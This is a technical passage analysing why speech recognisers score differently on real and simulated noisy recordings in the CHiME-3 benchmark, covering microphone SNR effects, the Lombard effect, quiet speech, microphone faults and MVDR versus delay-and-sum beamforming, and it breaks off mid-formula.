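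The error rate depends heavily on the microphone. In their 2015 paper, Barker and colleagues reported similar scores for all forward-facing microphones, but Vincent and colleagues later found large differences when they trained a stronger recogniser on microphone 5 and tested it on each microphone in turn. On the real test recordings, the WER was 18.9% with microphone 5, 22.6% with microphone 6, 25.0% with microphone 1, 29.5% with microphone 3 and 75.5% with the rear-facing microphone. The 10.6-point spread between forward-facing microphones is nearly as large as the baseline's whole gap between real and simulated speech, so comparing real speech from one microphone with simulated speech from another would be meaningless.

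Even using the same microphone for both conditions does not guarantee the same SNR, because the simulation matches the SNR over all six microphones together, not at each one. Barker and colleagues found that microphone 6 recorded about 3 dB louder than microphones 4 and 5. In a real recording, this difference does not affect the SNR, because a more sensitive microphone makes voice and noise louder by the same amount. In the simulated recordings, the added voice is equally strong at every microphone, and only the noise level varies with the microphone's sensitivity.

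Take two microphones that both have a real SNR of 3 dB, the second being twice as sensitive in terms of power:

| | Microphone A | Microphone B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real speech power | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Noise power | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Real SNR | 3.0 dB | 3.0 dB | 3.0 dB |
| Simulated speech power | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Simulated SNR | 4.8 dB | 1.8 dB | 3.0 dB |

The total error on simulated speech can be correct even if the speech is too easy at one microphone and too hard at another. In CHiME-3, for example, it could be too easy at microphone 5, which the baseline used, and too hard at microphone 6.

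The rear-facing microphone adds a smaller error in the other direction. Suppose the voice has twice the power of the noise at the five forward-facing microphones and half the power of the noise at the rear one. The SNR is then 3.0 dB at each forward-facing microphone but 2.4 dB over all six. The simulation would give every microphone 2.4 dB, which would make speech from the forward-facing ones slightly too hard to recognize.

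The CHiME-3 and CHiME-4 results fit this explanation. Both contests had a GMM recogniser trained on microphone 5, but CHiME-4 tested it on a mixture of microphones. On the test set, its WER rose by 4.3 points on real speech and by 11.7 points on simulated speech. On the development set, the increases were 3.5 and 5.8 points. WER rose more on simulated speech in both sets, as one would expect if microphone 5 had made that speech too easy to recognise. Other details of the recogniser may also have changed between the contests, so this is not proof. The neural network must have changed, since its WER on real test speech fell from 33.4% to 27.7% even though most microphones are worse than number 5.

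Training probably helped the baseline on simulated speech too. Of its 8,738 training utterances, 82% were simulated in much the same way as the test recordings, with noise from the same kinds of places. The Baidu recogniser had learned from different noise, which could explain why it did so much worse than the baseline on simulated speech (error rates of 45.05% against 21.5%) but better on real speech (21.79% against 33.4%).

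But training cannot explain the human scores. Nobody had trained the transcribers on either kind of recording, and they still made nearly three times as many errors on simulated speech as on real speech, so the simulated recordings they heard must have been harder to understand. The baseline made fewer errors than the transcribers on simulated speech (21.5% against 31.33%), although it made almost three times as many on real speech. Its vocabulary of about 5,000 words matched the test sentences, which gave it an advantage over people, but it had the same advantage on real speech.

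A different microphone is a plausible explanation. The Baidu researchers used one channel per utterance and did not report which. It was probably not the rear-facing microphone, whose real recordings are so poor that a WER of 21.79% would be surprising. A more sensitive forward-facing microphone would make the simulated speech harder, as in the example above, but it is doubtful that this would be enough to produce a 31% error rate among human listeners. Faulty simulated files would also fit the figures. Swapped column headings are less likely, because the preprint's text describes the machine's relative disadvantage as larger on real speech, which is true only with the headings as printed.

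A simple experiment could settle much of this. It would run a recogniser trained without CHiME data on the real and simulated test recordings from each forward-facing microphone. If the SNR explanation is correct, the gap should be more positive at microphone 5 than at microphone 6, and it should even out across microphones once the simulated speech has the correct SNR at each one. Repeating the test with the CHiME-3 baseline would show how much the training data contributes.

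### Reporting a comparison

A comparison should use the same sentences, talkers and microphone in all three conditions. It should name the microphone and give the raw error rates, the scoring rules, the date and version of the recogniser, and the noise used in training. A compact statement for the CHiME-3 neural network could read: "Test set, four talkers, microphone 5, trained on CHiME-3 real and simulated noise: 33.4% real, 21.5% simulated, gap +11.9 points (bus +31.2, café +10.9, pedestrian area +5.5, street +0.2)."

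The report should also give results by talker. Barker and colleagues divided the real test recordings into 16 sessions, one for each talker in each place. Several contest systems with an overall WER of 9 to 12% reached 20 to 30% in at least one session. The real and simulated recordings in a CHiME-3 pair may have different voices, so the results by talker should compare each person's live readings with simulations made from the same person's booth readings, even though the sentences differ.

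A paired significance test shows whether a gap could be due to chance variation between sentences. It starts from the difference in errors between the real and simulated recordings of each sentence. Suppose three sentences have 20, 15 and 25 words, and the recogniser makes 6, 2 and 7 errors on the real versions and 3, 4 and 5 on the simulated ones. The error rates are 25% (15 errors in 60 words) and 20% (12 in 60), a gap of 5 points. The differences, real minus simulated, are +3, −2 and +2.

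If the condition made no difference, each of these differences could just as well have had the opposite sign. There are eight possible combinations of signs, and in six of them the total is at least as far from zero as the observed +3. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if only chance were at work, is therefore 6/8, or 0.75. Three sentences are too few to prove anything, but the same method works for 1,320 pairs, where a computer can draw several thousand random combinations of signs instead of listing them all.

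Vincent and colleagues used a related test to compare recognisers on identical recordings. On the 1,320 real test utterances, differences of about 0.7 points between two recognisers were statistically significant at the 5% level, but differences of 0.2 to 0.3 points were not. Comparing real with simulated speech is less precise because the two recordings in a pair are separate readings of the same sentence.

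To show that the result holds for other talkers, the test has to compare talkers rather than sentences, and four talkers are too few. Even if all four have more errors on real speech, the probability that all four would agree in direction by chance is 2 × (1/2)^4, or 12.5%. With six talkers it is 3.1%. A test that only counts which condition is harder for each talker therefore needs at least six talkers, all with the same result, to reach the 5% level.

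## How to find out what causes the gap

A real recording and its simulated copy differ in several ways at once, so an experimenter can learn little about the cause of a gap from its size. To find the cause, the experimenter has to change one thing and hold the rest constant. CHiME-3 allows some of these comparisons, and later experiments provide a few of the others.

A possible cause of the gap has to differ between a live recording and its simulated copy. Loud noise makes live speech hard to recognise, but the simulated copy contains nearly the same noise at the same estimated SNR, so loud noise raises both error rates. It can widen a gap that has another cause, but it cannot cause one alone. Much of the published analysis of CHiME-3 explains why some live sentences are harder to recognise than others, not why live sentences are harder than their simulated copies.

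| Suspect | Does it differ between real and simulated speech? | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech produced in noise | Yes | The same people reading in quiet and with noise in their headphones, both mixed with the same noise at the same SNR |
| Faulty microphones | Yes | The gap with and without the affected pairs |
| Level and type of noise | Only through errors in the estimated noise | Real minus simulated errors in each pair, plotted against SNR |
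| Movement | Partly, since the copy imitates only the time delays | Real minus simulated errors in each pair, plotted against speed |
| Places or microphones missing from the training data | No, if both halves use the same ones | The same test recordings after training with and without them |

### The talkers

The baseline's gap was at most two points with the four development talkers and about 12 points with the four test talkers. From the development set to the test set, the neural network's WER rose by 17.3 points on real speech and 7.2 points on simulated speech. Anything that made the test talkers hard to recognise even in the booth, or that lowered their SNR, also affects the simulated recordings, so it should be part of the 7.2 points. The other 10.1 points of the rise on real speech appeared only when the test talkers spoke in the noisy places.

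This is evidence against two explanations that fit the high test error rates well. Barker and colleagues (2016) point to lower SNRs in the test set and to one woman who read 4.5 to 5.5 syllables per second, while most talkers read 3.5 to 4.5. But the simulation copies the SNR, and they measured her speed in the booth, so her simulated sentences are fast too. Both facts help explain why the test set is hard, but not why its real half is so much harder than its simulated half.

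Barker and colleagues found in 2015 that the test talkers also caused more errors than the development talkers on the headset microphone, in all four places. The tablet's microphones and the distance between mouth and tablet therefore cannot be the whole cause. One of the four test talkers had error rates in the same range as the development talkers, but the other three, in the organisers' words, "appeared to have particularly challenging speaking styles".

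These clues support Vincent and colleagues' view that the test talkers, unlike the development talkers, spoke less intelligibly in noise than in the booth. This explanation fits the pattern better than any other single one, but it rests on elimination. Neither group of researchers reports a listening test or reports comparing each talker's headset recordings from the booth with those from the noisy places.

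Anyone with the corpus can make that comparison by using one recogniser to transcribe each person's headset recordings from the booth and from the four places. The headset picks up some background noise, so they would first need to add noise at the same level to the booth recordings. If errors then rose in the noisy places for the three difficult test talkers but not for the development talkers, the way those three spoke would be the likely cause.

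### The Lombard effect

People raise their voice by reflex when they cannot hear it properly. This is called the Lombard effect, after Étienne Lombard, who first described it in 1909. *Synthesizing the Lombard Effect* (2026), a paper on computer-generated speech, lists the typical signs as more vocal effort, higher pitch, slower speech, clearer articulation and a flatter spectrum, in which high frequencies are stronger than usual relative to low ones. CHiME-3's simulation copies only the level of the speech.

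Marxer, Barker and colleagues (2018) isolated the Lombard effect in *The impact of the Lombard effect on audio and visual speech recognition*. In a sound-insulated booth, 54 people each read 50 short sentences twice, once in quiet and once while noise at 80 dB played through closed headphones. The noise did not reach the microphone, so both recordings were clean. The headphones slightly muffled the talkers' own voices, so the researchers played each talker's voice back to them to compensate.

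They then added noise to both readings by computer. The sentences had the form "place blue at A 2 please", and the score was the percentage of letters and digits that a GMM recogniser got right. The talkers had raised their voices by 6.5 dB on average in the Lombard readings, so the researchers also made a level-matched version by turning those readings down to the level of the plain ones before adding the noise. The table gives the SNR of the plain readings, and the SNR of Lombard speech at its natural level is several decibels higher.

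| Training speech | Test speech | −12 dB | −9 dB | −6 dB | −3 dB | 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 45.6 | 64.5 | 73.6 | 79.0 | 85.6 |
| Plain | Lombard, natural level | 35.2 | 42.9 | 48.8 | 54.4 | 64.6 |
| Plain | Lombard, level-matched | 47.2 | 60.2 | 65.2 | 69.1 | 75.7 |
| Lombard, natural level | Lombard, natural level | 75.9 | 80.2 | 83.7 | 85.6 | 88.3 |
| Lombard, level-matched | Lombard, level-matched | 64.1 | 71.0 | 76.1 | 78.9 | 82.0 |

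The level-matched row comes closest to CHiME-3, where the real and simulated recordings have the same estimated SNR. At 0 dB, a recogniser trained on plain speech got 14.4% of the keywords wrong in plain speech and 24.3% wrong in level-matched Lombard speech. The talkers, sentences, noise and SNR were the same, so the change in speaking style alone produced this gap of about 10 points.

The larger losses at the natural level are partly due to the experiment's design. The researchers trained a separate recogniser for each noise level, so a louder voice was itself unfamiliar to the recogniser. A recogniser trained on many noise levels should be less affected.

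Lombard speech is not inherently harder to recognise. When the training speech matched the test speech, the recogniser did much better on Lombard speech than on plain speech in heavy noise, even after level matching (64.1% against 45.6% at −12 dB). Marxer and colleagues explain this by counting the moments and frequencies at which the voice is at least 3 dB stronger than the noise. Lombard speech has more of these because talkers shift energy to frequencies that the noise covers less. At 0 dB, where noise covers less of the speech, the recogniser did slightly better on plain speech.

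Ma, Petridis and Pantic (2019), in *Investigating the Lombard Effect Influence on End-to-End Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, used the same recordings with an end-to-end network. They trained one network on speech mixed with a babble of voices at signal-to-noise ratios from −15 to 6 dB, and tested it on 12 people not in the training data. A network trained only on plain speech made fewer errors on Lombard speech than on plain speech between −15 and −6 dB, but more errors above about −3 dB. Tests that add noise to plain speech therefore overestimate errors in very loud noise and underestimate them in moderate noise.

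The predicted effect on CHiME-3 depends on which estimate of its SNR is right. At the organisers' 2015 estimate of 5 dB, the Lombard effect should make real speech harder to recognise. At their 2017 estimate of −5 to 0 dB, it could make real speech harder or easier to recognise. For everyday use, Marxer and colleagues estimate that a normal voice of about 70 dB in 80 dB of noise would have an SNR of −10 dB, but that talkers raise the SNR to between −7 and +3 dB.

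The differences between talkers may matter most for CHiME-3. The average rise in level ranged from 3 to 13 dB across the 54 talkers. After level matching, the recogniser trained on plain speech lost no accuracy for some talkers but a good deal for others. Two groups of four drawn from such a population could easily differ as much as the development and test talkers did.

Both experiments used a tiny vocabulary and a fixed sentence pattern, and the effect may differ in size for newspaper sentences. *Exploring Sentence Type Effects on the Lombard Effect and Intelligibility Enhancement* (2023) points out that existing Lombard collections differ in language, noise and sentence type all at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of sentence type. The paper also cites evidence that the Lombard effect varies with the type and level of the noise, whereas Marxer and colleagues found no systematic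 differences in the studies that had compared noises directly. Until someone settles this, it is safest to have talkers hear the noise of the place under study and read the actual test sentences.

Lombard speech in the training data reduces the mismatch. Ma and colleagues tested this with a recogniser that also used video of the talker's lips. Adding one Lombard sentence for every four plain ones removed about half the disadvantage of training on plain speech alone.

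### Quiet speech on the bus

The Lombard effect was probably not the main cause of the baseline's gap in CHiME-3. If it were, the gap should be widest where people had to raise their voices most, but the results show nearly the opposite. The test gap was 0.2 points on the street, where noise reached the highest levels, and 31.2 points on the buses, which were clearly the quietest of the four places.

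Barker and colleagues describe the talkers' hushed voices on the bus as a "confidential" style. Such a voice is breathier and less distinct, and turning down the volume of a booth recording does not reproduce these qualities. Quiet speech is therefore more likely than the Lombard effect to explain the widest part of the gap. Sound reflected from windows and seats close to the talker may also contribute, because the simulation leaves reflections out.

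*Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested current dictation systems on 107 people who read the same passage in a studio, first normally and then in a whisper. On normal speech, every system had a WER between 0.8 and 2.5%. On whispered speech, one system's WER rose only from 1.2 to 2.1%, while that of another, which put a speech detector in front of the open recogniser Whisper, rose from 1.0 to 42.9%. Nearly all of the second system's errors on whispered speech were missing words, because the detector had discarded the audio before Whisper could transcribe it.

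A whisper is more extreme than a hushed voice on a bus. CHiME-3 also supplied its sentences already cut out of the recordings, so speech detection errors cannot explain the baseline's results there. But a product that has to find the speech itself could lose many words on a quiet bus, and a test with ready-cut sentences would not reveal this. Counting deletions separately from substitutions is an easy way to spot the problem.

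*BERSting at the Screams* (2025), a benchmark of shouted, emotional and distant speech, found that shouting also made every recogniser it tested less accurate, with a 33% increase in WER for the two most affected. The recordings used the same phrases throughout, so word choice cannot be the reason.

### Faulty microphones

To measure how much microphone faults add to the gap, an experimenter removes every pair with a fault and scores both halves again.

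Barker and colleagues did this for the real half. They counted a channel as faulty if its loudness over time had a correlation below 0.8 with that of every other channel. The winning CHiME-3 system, from the Japanese company NTT, had a WER of 5.8% on all real test recordings and 4.7% on those without faulty channels. Much of the difference came from a single session (one talker in one place), where the WER had been around 12%. Nearly all other systems improved too, but many still had unusually bad sessions, so something else caused those.

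Microphone faults can explain very little of the baseline's gap. The baseline used only microphone 5, and the organisers' count by session lists 12 faults on that microphone in the 1,320 real test sentences. Even if the recogniser got every word wrong in those 12 recordings and every word right in their simulated copies, this would account for less than one point of the 11.9-point gap. The distribution of faults does not match the gap either, since the count shows only a few on the test buses and many more at the street junctions.

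Systems that combine several microphones are more vulnerable to a bad channel, because a single one can spoil the combined signal. Nobody has published the gap for such systems with the faulty pairs removed from both halves.

### Noise and movement

Barker and colleagues also looked for properties of the real recordings that go with a high WER. They calculated the correlation, which runs from −1 to +1, between each property and WER across sentences. One property was short-time objective intelligibility (STOI), a score designed to predict how well people will understand noisy speech. It measures how closely the rise and fall of energy in each of 15 frequency bands follows that of the clean speech. A high score means the noise has left this pattern mostly intact.

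| Property of the real test sentence | Best system | Average of the 15 best | Average of all systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | −0.12 | −0.19 | −0.23 |
| SNR, weighted for human hearing | −0.06 | −0.19 | −0.24 |
| STOI | −0.12 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| Talker's speed of movement | +0.12 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| Speaking rate | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.06 |

Sentences with a better SNR or STOI had fewer errors, and STOI predicted errors better than SNR for typical systems. But both relationships are weak. Judging by the squared correlations, a straight-line relationship with STOI accounts for about 9% of the variation in errors, and one with SNR for about 5%. Some of the weakness may come from the measurements, since both need the clean speech, which the organisers had to estimate from the headset signal.

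The published correlations between SNR and errors use only the real recordings. Even a strong correlation would not explain the gap, because each simulated copy has the same target SNR as the real recording. To investigate the gap, researchers could subtract the errors on the copy from the errors on the real recording and compare the difference with the SNR. If the difference grew as the SNR fell, it would point to a problem that occurs mainly in loud noise, such as a stronger Lombard effect or noise that leaked into the speech estimate.

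The data also do not support changeable noise as a cause of the gap. Barker and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the first five seconds of a stretch of background noise and measured how well it described the next fifteen. Café and pedestrian noise stayed closest to the model, bus noise matched it less well, and street noise changed fastest. But most systems made their fewest errors in the street. A passing lorry changes the noise level a lot, but smoothly, whereas the clatter of a cup in a café is hard to predict from the preceding seconds.

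The organisers' later measurements gave little support to their initial suspicion that the buses were difficult because vibration made the tablet hard to hold steady. The estimated movement was greatest in the street, and it had almost no relationship with the WER of typical systems. For the best system, the correlation was +0.12, which suggests a small effect. Most talkers kept fairly still during a sentence, so these results do not cover someone who dictates while walking.

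### Unfamiliar places and microphones

The baseline was trained on noise from all four kinds of place, so unfamiliar surroundings probably don't explain its gap. They are a more likely cause for a recogniser trained elsewhere. To measure their effect, Vincent and colleagues trained a neural network recogniser on data from three of the four kinds of place, then compared it with one trained on the same amount of data from all four. They tested both on real speech from all four. Leaving out one kind of place raised the average test WER from 19.5% to between 19.9% and 20.4%.

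The average makes the effect look smaller than it is, because three quarters of the test recordings still came from familiar kinds of place. The figures for the omitted place alone are more useful:

| Place | WER with the place in the training data (%) | WER without it (%) | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 32.75 | 35.50 | 2.75 |
| Café | 19.41 | 20.92 | 1.51 |
| Pedestrian area | 13.45 | 15.66 | 2.21 |
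| Street junction | 12.40 | 12.94 | 0.54 |

An unfamiliar place thus raised the WER by about 1.8 points on average, much less than the 20-point difference between the bus and the street when the training data include both. Training on more bus noise did not solve the problem either. Among recognisers trained on a single kind of place, the one trained on buses had the highest WER on bus recordings, 45.6%, and the one trained on streets had the lowest, 40.3%.

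A neural network front end that separated speech from noise had a similar weakness. When its training data contained no bus recordings, the WER on buses rose from 18.8% to 22.6%. Leaving out any of the other places did not noticeably raise the overall average WER.

Changing the training microphone had little effect. On real test speech from microphone 5, the WER ranged from 16.8 to 18.9% depending on which of the six microphones supplied the training data, and training on microphone 5 itself gave the worst result. The choice of test microphone matters far more, as the previous section showed. But all six microphones were the same model and were fitted to the same tablet, so the result may not hold for a different device.

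### What four test talkers cannot settle

The evidence that the test talkers contribute to the gap comes from comparing four of them with four development talkers. If the three difficult test talkers had higher error rates than all the development talkers, and the fourth ranked somewhere among the development talkers, a standard rank test would give a p-value between 6 and 20%, depending on the fourth talker's rank. The test works by considering all 70 ways to split eight people into two groups of four. The difference between the groups could therefore be due to chance in who volunteered.

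The talkers differ in their recording conditions as well as their voices. Each talker recorded in each kind of place in only one session, so a talker's effect on the bus results cannot be separated from the effect of that particular journey. The organisers also recorded the test set last, when the equipment was worn. More sentences from the same sessions would not separate these effects.

The missing experiment would combine Marxer and colleagues' booth method with CHiME-3's live recordings. The same people would read the same sentences under three conditions:

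- A: read in a quiet booth, with noise from the real place added by computer.
- B: read in the booth with that noise in the headphones, and with the same noise added by computer at the same SNR as in A.
- C: read and recorded live in the real place.

The gap then splits into two parts:

C − A = (B − A) + (C − B).

The first part, B − A, is the effect of speaking style. The second, C − B, is the effect of all other differences between the live recording and the simulation, including reflections, microphone faults and errors in the estimated noise. If the WERs were 20% for A, 27% for B and 32% for C, speaking style would account for 7 of the 12 percentage points between A and C.

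The noise in the headphones has to be as loud as it was in the real place, because its loudness determines how much people raise their voices. The CHiME-3 recordings do not show how loud the noise was, because the organisers did not calibrate the recorder against a sound level meter. New live sessions would need a sound level meter.

Headphones can reproduce the noise of a bus but not the presence of other passengers. In a fourth condition, experimenters could ask people to read as if they did not want to disturb someone in the next seat, or could seat a stranger next to them. Without this condition, the experiment might underestimate the effect of speaking style on buses, because nobody in the booth would have a reason to speak quietly.

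The estimate becomes more precise with more talkers. If the effect of speaking style varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over four talkers would have a standard error of 5 points, too large to distinguish a 7-point effect from none. The standard error would be 2 points with 25 talkers and about 1.4 with 54, the number in Marxer and colleagues' study.

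## Why microphone-array processing can succeed on simulated noise and fail on real noise

The CHiME-3 scores discussed so far mostly come from a single microphone with no noise removal. The organisers also supplied a beamformer that combined the signals of the tablet's microphones. After retraining on beamformed speech, the GMM recogniser's WER fell from 21.6% to 10.6% on simulated test speech but rose from 33.2% to 37.4% on real test speech. A team with only the simulated recordings would have adopted the beamformer, even though it made the recogniser worse in real noise.

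The simulated voice reaches the microphones in exactly the way the beamformer's formula assumes, and a real voice does not.

### How an MVDR beamformer works

The supplied front end is a minimum variance distortionless response (MVDR) beamformer, which processes each frequency separately. For each frequency and short frame of sound, one complex number per microphone gives the signal's strength and phase (its position within the wave's cycle). The beamformer multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. If the column y holds the microphone signals and the column w the weights, the output is wᴴy, where ᴴ turns a column into a row and reverses the sign of every phase.

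The choice of weights depends on the noise and on the talker. The noise covariance matrix Φ contains the noise power at each microphone and the similarity of the noise between each pair of microphones. The steering vector d describes how the voice arrives at each microphone relative to the others. The noise power left in the output is wᴴΦw, and the voice keeps its full strength if wᴴd = 1. The MVDR beamformer solves

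minimise wᴴΦw subject to wᴴd = 1.

At the minimum, Φw must be a multiple of d, so w = λΦ⁻¹d for some number λ. The constraint then gives λ = 1 / (dᴴΦ⁻¹d), and therefore

w = Φ⁻¹d / (dᴴΦ⁻¹d).

Only d protects the voice. If the voice actually arrives as h, its gain is wᴴh, which can be far below 1.

The CHiME-3 beamformer calculates d from the talker's position, which it tracks through the sentence. A delay of τ seconds shifts the phase at frequency f by 2πfτ, so the estimated delays determine all the phases in d. In *Microphone Array Signal Processing and Deep Learning for Speech Enhancement*, Haeb-Umbach, Nakatani and colleagues (2025) rank the usual models of sound propagation from a full impulse response down to pure delays, the simplest. Pure delays require a space without reflections and a talker so far away that the voice is equally strong at every microphone. A tablet user's mouth is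 only 20 to 50 centimetres away, while the outermost microphones are almost 28 centimetres apart.

The CHiME-3 simulation also uses pure delays, derived from the same kind of position tracking. If the tracker finds the right position, the constraint holds exactly for simulated speech. In a real recording, a reflection a fifth as strong as the direct sound can shift the phase at a microphone by up to 0.2 radians. The shift differs between microphones and frequencies, so no single direction fits the voice.

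### A two-microphone example

Suppose that two microphones record noise of power 1 with a correlation of 0.95. The assumed phase difference for the voice is 0.2 radians, but the voice really reaches both microphones in phase. Then

Φ = [1, 0.95; 0.95, 1], d = (1, e^(−0.2j)) and h = (1, 1).

The talker's gain is

|dᴴΦ⁻¹h| / (dᴴΦ⁻¹d) = cos(0.1) × (1 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95 × cos(0.2)) ≈ 0.72.

The table compares this with other cases. Delay-and-sum is a simpler beamformer that shifts the signals to line up the voice and averages them.

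| Beamformer | Phase difference of the voice | Talker's gain | Noise power left | Change in SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVDR, set to 0.2 radians | 0.2 radians, as in a simulated copy | 1.00 | 0.71 | +1.5 dB |
| MVDR, set to 0.2 radians | 0, as in the real recording | 0.72 | 0.71 | −1.3 dB |
| Delay-and-sum, set to 0.2 radians | 0 | 0.995 | 0.97 | +0.1 dB |
| MVDR, set to 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 | +0.1 dB |

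With the same weights and noise, the MVDR beamformer improves the simulated copy by 1.5 dB and makes the real recording 1.3 dB worse. It removes noise by subtracting one microphone's signal from the other's. This works well because the noise is almost the same in both signals, but it also removes a voice that is the same in both.

The loss depends strongly on how similar the noise is at the two microphones. With the same phase error, the talker's gain would be 0.98 at a noise correlation of 0.5 and 0.33 at 0.99. High correlations are normal at low frequencies. When noise arrives equally from all directions, the noise at two microphones 10 centimetres apart has a correlation of about 0.95 at 300 Hz.

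Engineers often reduce this sensitivity by diagonal loading, which adds a constant to the diagonal of Φ. In the example, adding 0.1 raises the talker's gain from 0.72 to 0.88, but it also raises the remaining noise power from 0.71 to 0.80. The CHiME-3 beamformer already used diagonal loading. It would have needed some even without this sensitivity, because it estimated the noise matrix for up to six microphones from no more than 800 milliseconds of sound before each sentence, or about 24 overlapping frames.

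### The scores with the supplied beamformer

Barker and colleagues tested the beamformer with recognisers trained in different ways.

| Acoustic model and training speech | Test speech | Development: real | Simulated | Test: real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMM, clean | Unprocessed | 55.7 | 50.3 | 79.8 | 63.3 |
| GMM, clean | Beamformed | 41.9 | 21.7 | 78.1 | 25.6 |
| GMM, noisy | Unprocessed | 18.7 | 18.7 | 33.2 | 21.6 |
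| GMM, noisy and beamformed | Beamformed | 20.6 | 9.8 | 37.4 | 10.6 |
| Neural network, noisy | Unprocessed | 16.1 | 14.3 | 33.4 | 21.5 |
| Neural network, noisy and beamformed | Beamformed | 17.7 | 8.2 | 33.8 | 11.2 |

The organisers suspected that retraining was part of the problem. Most of the training sentences are simulated, and after beamforming they are much cleaner than real speech, so the recogniser learns from speech unlike the real test recordings. This does not affect the recogniser trained on clean speech, because its training data never passed through the beamformer. Yet beamforming reduced its WER by 60% on simulated test speech and by only 2% on real test speech, so retraining cannot be the whole explanation.

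On the real development set, the beamformer helped the clean-trained recogniser, reducing its WER from 55.7% to 41.9%. But it made both retrained recognisers slightly worse on the same recordings, where the mismatch in the training data probably cancelled a modest benefit from beamforming.

Contest teams found the same mismatch in later processing stages. Vincent and colleagues report that one team using MVDR beamforming got better results on real test speech by training its recogniser on real speech alone. Another team found that, with MVDR beamforming, correcting for differences in talkers' vocal tract length had opposite effects on real and simulated speech. With a different beamformer, the effects were in the same direction. A poor choice of front end can therefore make results on simulated speech misleading when choosing later components.

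### Reflections or microphone differences?

Vincent and colleagues attribute the failure on real speech to early reflections and, to a lesser extent, reverberation. This explanation fits the mathematics, and researchers had long known that beamformers steered by an estimated direction are fragile in real rooms. But the simulated speech also omits differences in microphone sensitivity, which break the same constraint.

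The two-microphone beamformer can also lose performance when the voice arrives in phase as assumed, if the second microphone is 3 dB more sensitive. Barker and colleagues found about this difference between microphone 6 and its neighbours. Both the voice and the noise are then stronger at the second microphone, but d still represents the voice as equally strong at both. The talker's gain falls to 0.55 and the SNR worsens by 3.2 dB, a larger loss than the phase error caused. A beamformer that first evens out the microphone levels would avoid this loss. The problem does not arise in the simulated recordings.

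No published CHiME-3 experiment separates the effect of microphone differences from that of reflections. Vincent and colleagues leave open how the MVDR beamformer would perform if the simulation included realistic reflections. One could add the measured microphone differences to the simulated voice, then add reflections, and see which addition makes the beamformer fail.

The missing reflections in simulated speech can also make a useful method look ineffective. Several teams tried dereverberation, which removes the tail of reflections from speech. It improved results on real speech but helped less or even did harm on simulated speech, because there was no reverberation to remove.

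### Delay-and-sum and multichannel alignment

Delay-and-sum gives up some noise reduction to lower the risk of weakening the voice. Averaging two slightly misaligned copies of a voice weakens it very little (the gain in the example is 0.995). Multichannel alignment starts with the delay-and-sum output, uses cross-correlation to estimate the filter that relates each microphone's signal to that output, and then combines the signals through those filters. The filters can capture reflections and differences in level, which a delay cannot.

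Vincent and colleagues compare these methods using development-set scores from one contest team, Prudnikov and colleagues. The team left out the rear-facing microphone and retrained the GMM recogniser for each front end.

| Front end | Real WER (%) | Simulated WER (%) | Reduction in errors: real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.70 | 18.71 | – | – |
| MVDR | 18.20 | 10.78 | 3% | 42% |
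| Delay-and-sum | 12.43 | 14.52 | 34% | 22% |
| Multichannel alignment | 10.72 | 12.50 | 43% | 33% |

Of the three beamformers, MVDR is the best on simulated speech and the worst on real speech. The other two rank the same way in both conditions and help more on real speech.

The team also tried two filters that suppress the noise left after delay-and-sum. One raised the WER in both conditions. The other lowered it on simulated speech, from 14.52% to 14.14%, but raised it on real speech, from 12.43% to 12.75%. These differences are small, but simulated and real recordings would again lead to different choices.

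BeamformIt, a widely used delay-and-sum beamforming program, also weights the microphones by how well their signals agree. With it, the gap between real and simulated results on the test set can disappear or reverse. The table includes scores from *Multi-microphone speech recognition integrating beamforming, robust feature extraction, and advanced DNN/RNN backend* (Hori, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which describes an extension of the system that came second in CHiME-3.

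| Neural network recogniser used with BeamformIt | Real WER (%) | Simulated WER (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on beamformed speech, standard features | 20.17 | 23.86 | −3.7 |
| Hori and colleagues, trained on beamformed speech | 16.17 | 16.16 | 0.0 |
| Hori and colleagues, trained on unprocessed speech from microphone 5 | 14.86 | 14.23 | +0.6 |
| CHiME-4 reference system with its strongest language model | 11.51 | 10.90 | +0.6 |

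When trained on microphone 5 and used without beamforming, Hori and colleagues' recogniser had a WER of 23.66% on real test speech and 13.73% on simulated test speech. BeamformIt thus removed 37% of the errors on real speech but slightly increased those on simulated speech. A test on the simulated recordings alone would have suggested that combining five microphones did not help.

One possible reason is that simulated speech is probably too easy to recognize at microphone 5, as the section on error rates explained, and combining several microphones removes that advantage. The rear-facing microphone, which lowers the SNR of the whole simulated recording, may add to the effect. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

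### Beamformers that estimate the voice's path from masks

Newer beamformers can keep MVDR's strong noise reduction without calculating the voice's path from the talker's direction. Pfeifenberger, Zöhrer and Pernkopf point out that a steering vector based on direction covers only the direct path, so the beamformer may treat part of the talker's voice as noise. They instead use a mask to estimate the path, so the steering vector can include reflections.

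A mask gives each frequency in each frame a number between 0 and 1, according to how likely speech is to dominate there. This works because speech leaves many gaps between its strong frequencies and between syllables. If m(t) is the mask value in frame t at some frequency, the beamformer can estimate the speech covariance as

Φₓ = Σ m(t) y(t) y(t)ᴴ / Σ m(t).

Replacing m(t) with 1 − m(t) gives the noise covariance Φₙ. For example, mask values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in three frames give them weights of 0.50, 0.44 and 0.06 in the speech estimate, and of 0.08, 0.17 and 0.75 in the noise estimate. The MVDR weights then follow directly from the two matrices:

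w = Φₙ⁻¹Φₓu / trace(Φₙ⁻¹Φₓ),

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal and u selects a reference microphone. If the voice reaches the microphones as h, a perfect speech estimate is proportional to hhᴴ. The formula then becomes the earlier one with h in place of d, scaled so that the voice keeps the strength it has at the reference microphone. Reflections and microphone differences are part of h, so they no longer break the constraint, provided that they arrive within a single frame and that the mask is good.

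The NTT team, which won CHiME-3, used an MVDR beamformer with masks obtained by clustering, without a neural network. Vincent and colleagues report that this beamformer performed similarly on real and simulated speech. The weakness is therefore in the steering vector, not the MVDR principle.

Jahn Heymann's team at Paderborn University used a neural network to estimate the masks and a related beamformer, called generalised eigenvalue (GEV). It chooses the weights that maximise

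wᴴΦₓw / wᴴΦₙw,

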